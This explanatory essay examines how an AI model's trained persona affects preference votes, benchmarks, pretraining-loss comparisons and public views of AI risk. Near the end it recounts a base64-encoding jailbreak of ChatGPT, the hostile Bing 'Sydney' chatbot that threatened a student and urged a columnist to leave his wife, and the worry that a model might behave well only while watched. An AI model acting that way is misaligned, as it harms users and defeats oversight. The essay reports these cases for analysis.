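The ranking of the models was much steadier. When voters picked a winner, they chose the stronger model about two thirds of the time, and this share showed no trend in 2024. The data are compatible with a change of at most 1.9 points in either direction over seven months, during which "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share had fallen by up to 9 points during 2023, but only 8% of the votes came from that year.

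To explain how rejections can rise while rankings hold, Chen and colleagues use a simple model of a vote. A voter sees two answers of perceived quality q_a and q_b and has a threshold r, the lowest quality worth accepting. The voter says "both are bad" if

max(q_a, q_b) < r,

and otherwise prefers the better answer.

Suppose two unchanged models, A and B, answer the same 100 requests, and a voter scores each answer from 0 to 100:

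| Score of the better answer | Requests | A's answer is better | B's answer is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 16 | 10 | 6 |
| 50–59 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 60 or more | 75 | 50 | 25 |

With a threshold of 50, the voter rejects both answers in 16 of 100 comparisons. A wins 56 of the other 84, or 67%. Five months later, the voter has got used to better models and the threshold has risen to 60. The voter rejects both answers 25 times, and A wins 50 of the other 75, again 67%. Rejections have risen by 9 points, about as much as they did on Arena in five months, although neither model has changed.

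A's share stayed the same because A had won two thirds of the nine comparisons the voter now rejects. If A had won all nine, its share would have fallen from 70% (59 of 84) to 67%. A higher threshold therefore doesn't guarantee a steady ranking. Chen and colleagues base their prediction on psychological research suggesting that people compare two things side by side more consistently than they grade one against a remembered standard.

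The voter could also keep the threshold at 50 but start to notice flaws that take 10 points off every answer. The votes would be the same as with a higher threshold, so we couldn't tell from them which change had happened. Closer scrutiny would mean that people had become better at noticing flaws in polished answers, as Ruthenis did with Deep Research, while a higher threshold would mean only that they wanted better answers.

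### Other explanations for the harsher votes

Rejections rose by 1.30 points a month even on easy English requests with no follow-up, and by 1.57 points a month after the researchers adjusted for each request's language, length, difficulty and subject. Harder questions could still explain some of the rise, because the records contain no text and the requests may have become harder in ways these labels don't measure.

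A company can also change how it runs a fixed model, for example by giving it new standing instructions. The researchers looked for signs of this by testing whether the length of each model's answers stayed stable, and only 8 of the 40 models passed. Answers from Llama 3 70B grew 5.9% longer each month, while those from Claude 3 Opus became 3.2% shorter. Between models with stable lengths, rejections rose by 1.16 points a month. Changes in the models' answers may therefore explain some of the main result, but probably not most of it.

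The same voters became harsher over time, by 1.90 points a month among those active for at least a month. Newcomers also started out harsher the later they arrived, with their first vote 1.25 points more likely to be a rejection for each month. Changes in who was voting can't explain why the same voters became harsher, though the records identify voters by network address, which several people may share. Seeing a strong model in the previous comparison did not make the next vote harsher, so standards seem to rise gradually.

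The most likely cause is that people had become used to better AI. But the study didn't measure which other models each voter had used, and anything else that grew steadily over those months would fit the data equally well.

Chen and colleagues put the annual rise at about 21 points, an extrapolation because most pairs were on the site for only a few months. Pairs that lasted at least six months rose 1.10 points a month, or about 13 points a year. The data end in August 2024, so the current rate is unknown.

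### Reading complaints of decline

Voters became harsher about as fast as the models improved. An average model on the site in August 2024 should have scored about 78% against one from May 2023, yet voters rejected both answers in 20.6% of all votes, compared with 19.4% at the start. A developer who watched only that share would have seen no progress, even though models were improving rapidly. Part of what tuning adds to people's opinion of a model may disappear as they get used to it.

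Seventeen of the 18 most frequently judged models had a significant rise in rejections, so a company watching any of them might have concluded that its model had got worse. The researchers used votes on other models to estimate the monthly changes. When they subtracted these estimates, the average rise fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

Developers can make the same correction by keeping an old model in their tests. If rejections of a product rise by 6 points in three months and rejections of the old model rise by 5, a change in the product can account for only one point of the increase. Some complaints will reflect real changes. Chen and colleagues note that earlier research found the model behind ChatGPT behaved differently in June 2023 than in March.

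Rising standards could have contributed to the disappointment with GPT-5, but they don't explain why people wanted GPT-4o back, since higher standards should have lowered people's opinion of the older model too.

### Yardsticks that depend less on manner

A model's manner can affect preference votes more than any other measure of progress, because voters respond to length and layout as well as substance. It can affect scores on benchmarks with fixed answers much less. The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis combines several of these benchmarks with tests of practical work. The October 2026 version gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general questions. It excludes personality, which the firm measures in a separate benchmark. About 60% of the index comes from tests with private questions or answers, which are harder for developers to train for.

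Fine-tuning a model's habits can still affect its score on the index. Five percent of the score depends on how rarely the model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. If this component is 100 minus the hallucination rate, a model that cut that rate by 40 points by declining more often would gain two points on the index without knowing more. In October, the top three models scored 58, 57 and 55, so two points could change their order. Users would benefit from fewer false answers, but a forecaster could mistake the gain for greater knowledge or reasoning ability.

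Measuring personality separately helps evaluators interpret such gains. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) introduced an open-source toolkit for measuring models' personality traits, citing the concerns about Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena. If a new version wins more votes and has a different personality but the same test scores, the change in personality is a plausible explanation, though the tests may also have missed a real improvement.

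Tests of completed work are even harder to influence by tone. FrontierCode 2.0, which makes up 15% of the index, grades a coding agent's changes by whether the project's maintainer would merge them, and a friendly message doesn't fix a bug in the code. Clear code might make a maintainer more likely to accept a change, but clarity is part of good work because other programmers will have to read the code.

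Fine-tuning can still change an agent's success rate by changing its habits. If two agents can both repair a program, but one stops halfway to ask for permission and nobody is there to reply, that agent fails the task while the other finishes. An evaluator would need to read the record of each attempt to see that the agents differed in caution rather than programming skill.

### Pretraining loss

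The assistant persona can't affect pretraining loss, because developers measure it on the base model. The measure, also called log-perplexity, is based on how well the model predicts text it has not seen:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(p_i),

where p_i is the probability the model gave to the correct next token and N is the number of tokens. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the example of showing a model "I really like" and looking up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". If a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 10%, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.30, and the loss is their average, 1.46. A lower loss means better prediction.

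OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as a way to compare developers' models and inform shared safety standards. He published the losses of OpenAI's base models on the company's private code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token, so small differences in prediction can accompany large differences in what a finished system can do.

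The evaluation organization METR analyzed the figures for 13 of these models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Improvements in persona can't explain this acceleration. However, the faster rate is much less certain than the slow trend before it because it comes from less than a year of data.

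In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. He credits the progress between them almost entirely to post-training and the shift to reasoning models, and much of that training was aimed at correct answers rather than human approval. Pachocki says that letting a model reason step by step doesn't lower its perplexity. The loss therefore doesn't measure improvements in problem-solving that come after pretraining, or improvements in manner, so similar losses don't show that OpenAI only made the model more pleasant.

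Part of the flat stretch may also come from the way OpenAI measured the loss. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. Suppose one model's tokenizer cuts a line of code into ten tokens and another's cuts it into eight. If both models have a total loss of 9 on the line, they predict it equally well, but the first averages 0.90 per token and the second about 1.13. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artifact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested on only a small amount of code.

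Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objected to Pachocki's proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. For example, a developer could lower its loss on a test made of code by training on more code of the same kind.

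Kaplan also argued that using perplexity to pace development would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. This seems likely if regulators or companies set a limit on perplexity, because a developer near the limit could keep improving its model through later training that perplexity doesn't reflect. His objections are strong reasons not to use perplexity alone but weaker reasons not to use it alongside other tests, since it is one of the few measures that readers' impressions can't affect.

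Forecasters also can't predict from perplexity which abilities will appear at which loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, made this point when OpenAI released the figures. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70, but forecasters still have to work out what those abilities will be.

### What forecasters expected

Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) and found that most groups had underestimated progress. The public and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. If persona had badly inflated people's view of AI, one might expect their forecasts to have been too optimistic.

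Todd had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, it reached $100 billion by July. The FrontierMath result is stronger evidence of ability than the revenue because a pleasant manner may attract paying customers but doesn't help a model solve math problems.

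This record counts against the idea that AI's reputation has generally exceeded its progress. It doesn't show whether tuning makes people overrate the models they are using, because a forecast also depends on how fast people expect models to improve. Suppose the best current model can solve 30 of 100 problems, but a forecaster thinks it can solve 40 and predicts that next year's model will solve 50. If next year's model solves 80, the forecaster has overrated the current model by 10 problems and underrated the next by 30, but Todd's method would record only the second error.

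The predictions were also about finished systems, which improved through better base models, more computing power and training on checkable tasks as well as alignment fine-tuning. To isolate the effect of tuning, researchers could show one group of forecasters a base model's answers and another group the tuned assistant's, and give both groups the same test scores. If the second group predicted faster progress, the assistant's manner or usefulness would have affected their forecasts. The researchers could then check which group's forecasts were more accurate.

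## How the assistant persona bears on public views of risk

People may fear AI more if an assistant's persona leads them to overrate its capability, and so its power to do harm, but less if they overrate its kindness and assume it wouldn't want to do harm. Alignment fine-tuning may have both effects at once.

Suppose a reader's worry about AI, on a scale from 0 to 100, depends on these two impressions:

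| | Seems indifferent | Seems kind |
|---|---|---|
| Seems less capable | 30 | 20 |
| Seems very capable | 60 | 35 |

A base model that seems indifferent and less capable produces a worry of 30. If tuning makes it seem very capable and kind, worry rises to 35. Another reader might agree with the other numbers but put a capable, kind system at 25, in which case the same tuning lowers worry by 5 points. Both readers worry most about a system that seems capable but indifferent. *Beyond the Machine*, a theoretical paper on how people perceive AI, likewise predicts that AI will seem deeply threatening when its competence is extremely high and its warmth extremely low.

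In the persona experiments, a friendlier manner clearly raised perceived warmth but had little detectable effect on perceived competence. Making an existing assistant friendlier should therefore lower worry, if it changes worry at all. The effect of turning a base model into an assistant is harder to predict, because it may greatly change both perceived warmth and perceived competence.

### Experiments on human-likeness and warmth

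No known study varies alignment fine-tuning and measures how dangerous people think AI is. The closest experiments change how writers describe AI, or how a chatbot looks and talks.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, asked 815 Americans about AI before and after they read seven or eight pages about it. Some read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do". Others read the same article with that phrase changed to "the mechanisms behind them". Two more groups read similarly paired texts about recommendation systems, and a fifth read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. The questions covered general views, such as whether people might become unable to turn off advanced AI.

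The researchers used Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are if a text has an effect than if it has none. For the articles on catastrophe, the factor was about 147,000 for a more negative view of AI's impact on society and 37 for lower confidence in safety testing. Human-like wording made little difference. With both technologies combined, the data favored no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and were inconclusive on the other.

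The result for loss of control is less secure than that count suggests. It was inconclusive for the language-model texts alone, and even the articles on catastrophe had no clear effect on views of loss of control among their 97 readers. The participants also came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports substantial differences between a Prolific sample and a nationally representative one. Random assignment kept the comparison between wordings fair, but people outside Prolific might react more strongly. The participants were also reading about a model that "thinks", which is quite different from talking with a model that seems to think.

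Experiments with chatbots measure narrow kinds of risk, such as the risk of following financial advice. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) gave 1,256 people a chatbot financial adviser and varied how human-like its design was. People who found the adviser more human-like trusted its ability more and felt more emotional trust in it, and both kinds of trust were associated with seeing less risk in following its advice. Among people who knew a lot about finance, however, human-likeness was associated with higher perceived risk. The same persona could therefore reassure novices and make experts more wary. But someone who thinks a chatbot's investment tip is safe may still think AI is dangerous for society.

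Human-likeness doesn't seem to make AI look more powerful, either. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports an experiment in several countries in which participants rated the most human-like version of a chatbot as more human-like than the least human-like one, but not detectably more intelligent or competent.

Warmth may matter more for trust in AI than for trust in people. *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them* reports an experiment with a trust game, in which players decide how much to entrust to a partner. Competence raised trust about equally for human and AI partners, but warmth had a much stronger effect for AI, and players trusted cold AI partners least. The researchers connect this with fears that AI could turn against humanity. That is a reasonable guess, but players may also avoid a cold partner because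 they expect to lose the game.

Cui, Qiao and Liu (2026), in *The impact of anthropomorphism on perceived warmth-competence of AI*, found that describing AI in human terms indirectly raised people's willingness to work with it by making it seem warmer. Pictures of human-like robots lowered that willingness, and this effect depended on how much people felt AI threatened human uniqueness.

### What surveys show about ability and concern

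Many people who doubt AI's ability still worry about it, which suggests that apparent ability may not be the main source of worry. For *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025. Of these, 40% said generative AI would be "very" or "extremely" risky for society. Only 22% agreed that such systems "can make the right decisions without human supervision", and 26% that they can tell true from false. Just over half (53%) had seen AI give a wrong answer that sounded real.

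Greater competence could reassure people who fear such mistakes but alarm people who fear that AI will become too powerful. A single question about "risk" combines the two fears.

YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 American citizens between March 31 and April 2 about AI's abilities and their concerns about it. On translation, 47% thought AI was already better than professionals and 19% thought it was worse. On complex ethical decisions, 10% thought it was already better and 58% thought it was worse. More than half (54%) thought AI was already more intelligent than people or was at least somewhat likely to become so, and 45% were very or somewhat concerned that it would "cause the end of the human race on Earth".

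These totals don't show whether the same people gave both answers, but the demographic breakdowns weigh slightly against the idea that apparent ability causes worry. Among college graduates, 57% trusted AI at least a fair amount to provide accurate information and 42% expected its effects on society to be positive. Among people without a degree, the figures were 42% and 25%. Men were also more trusting and more optimistic than women. In another YouGov poll, of 1,110 citizens in July 2026, Republicans generally rated AI's thinking more highly than Democrats did and were more likely to expect good effects from it.

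Group averages can mislead, though, because education, income and politics may affect both answers. People who already like AI may also use it more and judge it more generously. In the July poll, heavy users were more likely than people who rarely or never used AI to say that it reasons better than humans.

Trends over time tell a similar story. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who think AI is worse than people at driving fell by seven points between 2023 and 2026. The share who think it is worse at giving medical advice fell by five. Views of its harm ended almost where they began, as they did in two other series:

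| Answer | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% | 39% |
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | 52% | 52% |
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 46% | 45% |

The Pew figures come from Pew Research Center (2026), whose latest survey ran from June 22 to 28, 2026. The 2023 YouGov figure comes from an April poll of 20,810 adults. In Gallup's series, concern had fallen to 31% by 2025 before rising again, and among adults under 30 it rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

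Public concern about AI persisted as more people used chatbots. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about half of American adults now use them, up from a third in 2024. Using a polite assistant may have reassured some people, while news about jobs or misuse may have made others more worried. The surveys can't separate these effects.

The one large rise in Pew's series came earlier, from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023. ChatGPT spread during those months, but Bing's hostile chatbot also made the news, GPT-4 was released, and AI researchers issued public warnings. Sentience Institute, a research group, surveyed Americans in 2021 and 2023 and found that they attributed more of a mind to AI in the later survey and expected more harm from it. That is consistent with the idea that AI becomes more frightening as it seems more human, but equally consistent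 with several other explanations.

### The persona as a mask

Some writers worry that a polite persona makes people calmer about AI risk than they should be. The blogger Scott Alexander made the best-known version of this argument while discussing "Simulators", a September 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus. Janus argued that GPT continues text and, in doing so, can play any character the text calls for. In Janus's view, this made it different from the AI earlier thinkers had imagined, which was an agent with its own goal, a genie that follows orders or an oracle that answers questions.

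Alexander (2023), in *Janus' simulators*, applied Janus's simulator idea to ChatGPT. He argued that RLHF has made the simulator play one character, the "Helpful, Harmless, and Honest Assistant", all the time, rather than turning it into an honest assistant. He illustrated this with a popular cartoon of a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from horror fiction, wearing a mask. The assistant's statement that it is a machine learning model happens to be true, but on Alexander's account the model produces it the same way it would produce a threat from Darth Vader. Zack M. Davis, defending Janus's central idea in a comment, similarly distinguished the assistant character from "the AI itself".

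A strange system isn't necessarily dangerous. Alexander thought a pure text predictor might be fairly safe because it doesn't pursue goals, and that the danger could lie in the assistant persona if training produced an agent with bad aims. His evidence that the persona fits the model badly came from an earlier post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in December 2022. ChatGPT would explain how to hotwire a car if the user encoded the request in base 64, which wouldn't make it more persuasive to a person. He called the model "an alien that has been beaten into a shape" that looks vaguely human.

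The reply is that training changes what a model does, and harm comes from what it does. A model that refuses to help with a crime has become safer in that respect, whatever we call the process inside it. Alexander himself accepted that training generalizes. Penalizing one hateful statement makes a model less likely to produce others that the trainers never saw. One Astral Codex Ten reader argued similarly that the public face that earns a person the most reward gradually becomes their personality.

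Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment supports only the first half of this reply. Training for warmth changed more than the models' style, but it made them less accurate and more sycophantic. Alexander warned of a similar trade-off, in which penalizing unhelpful answers produces more false ones, and penalizing false answers produces more offensive ones.

How much good manners say about safety depends on how common they are among unsafe models. Suppose half of all models are safe, and that 95% of safe models and 80% of unsafe ones are polite, because every developer trains for politeness. Then

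P(safe | polite) = 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%,

P(safe | hostile) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20) = 20%.

Politeness raises the estimate by only four points, while hostility lowers it by thirty. If developers made every model polite, people could learn nothing about a model from its politeness.

The two sides make different predictions about unfamiliar situations. If the persona is a mask, an odd encoding, an unusual role or a very long conversation should bring out behavior little like the model's usual behavior. If training changes behavior more deeply, models that behave well on ordinary requests should also do less harm on requests unlike any in their training. A fall in embarrassing public failures wouldn't show which side is right, because both expect one. Alexander predicted that OpenAI would probably solve its immediate public-relations problem, but he thought the approach would fail once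 a single mistake could be disastrous, or once a model could behave well only while someone was watching.

### Bing's "Sydney"

In February 2023 Microsoft gave testers a chatbot in its Bing search engine, internally code-named Sydney, that was sometimes openly hostile. It insisted to one user that the year was still 2022 and called him rude for disagreeing. It told a student who had published its instructions that its rules mattered more than not harming him. In a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, it said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

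Bing's ability explains little of the alarm it caused in February. The chatbot looked less competent when it got the year wrong, and threatening a student required no unusual skill. Microsoft confirmed in March that Bing had been running on GPT-4, but the people who were alarmed did not know that at the time.

Apparent intentions explain more, since the most widely shared messages were threats and declarations of desire. In Janus's view, these were lines for a character and did not reveal a settled aim. They were still a worrying sign of poor control, because Microsoft had plainly not meant to release a search engine that threatened its users. Microsoft first responded by limiting conversations to five turns, which gave the chatbot less time to drift into that character without making it less capable or kinder.

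When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March with a polite persona, the model's ability became the main concern. An open letter that month called for a pause on training more powerful models. So two products built on the same model, with different personas, worried people for different reasons. No survey isolated the effect of either product, and the letter's signers were not a representative sample of the public.

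### Two errors for policy

If public concern about a model depends on its manner, a government that follows that concern can review a model whose capabilities haven't changed and overlook one that has become more dangerous. Suppose a regulator reviews a model whenever public concern about it rises by 10 points or more. One company gives its model a smoother persona without changing what it can do, and concern rises from 30 to 45, so the regulator reviews it. Another company releases a model that can do twice as many dangerous tasks as its predecessor but has the same friendly manner. Concern stays at 45, so the regulator doesn't review it.

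ChatGPT's release came close to the first case, since its developers thought it was not fundamentally more capable than the models they already offered. But a review prompted by the public's surprise would still have been worthwhile if people had been underrating those earlier models. It would have been a mistake to regulate only the chat product, because developers could already build on the older models.

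Survey results have stayed flat since 2023 while models have become far more capable, which looks more like the second case. This doesn't prove that people missed the change, since someone who expected rapid progress in 2023 and worried accordingly would have no reason to worry more when it arrived. But the forecasting record suggests that most of the public expected less progress than there was, so at least some of them should probably have updated their views.

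Even widespread concern may not lead to action. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026. It found that 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A regulator could avoid depending on either figure by requiring a review when a model scores above a set threshold on tests of dangerous abilities. Testers could use any prompts or light training that bring those abilities out. Whether a model was reviewed would then depend on its test results rather than its persona.
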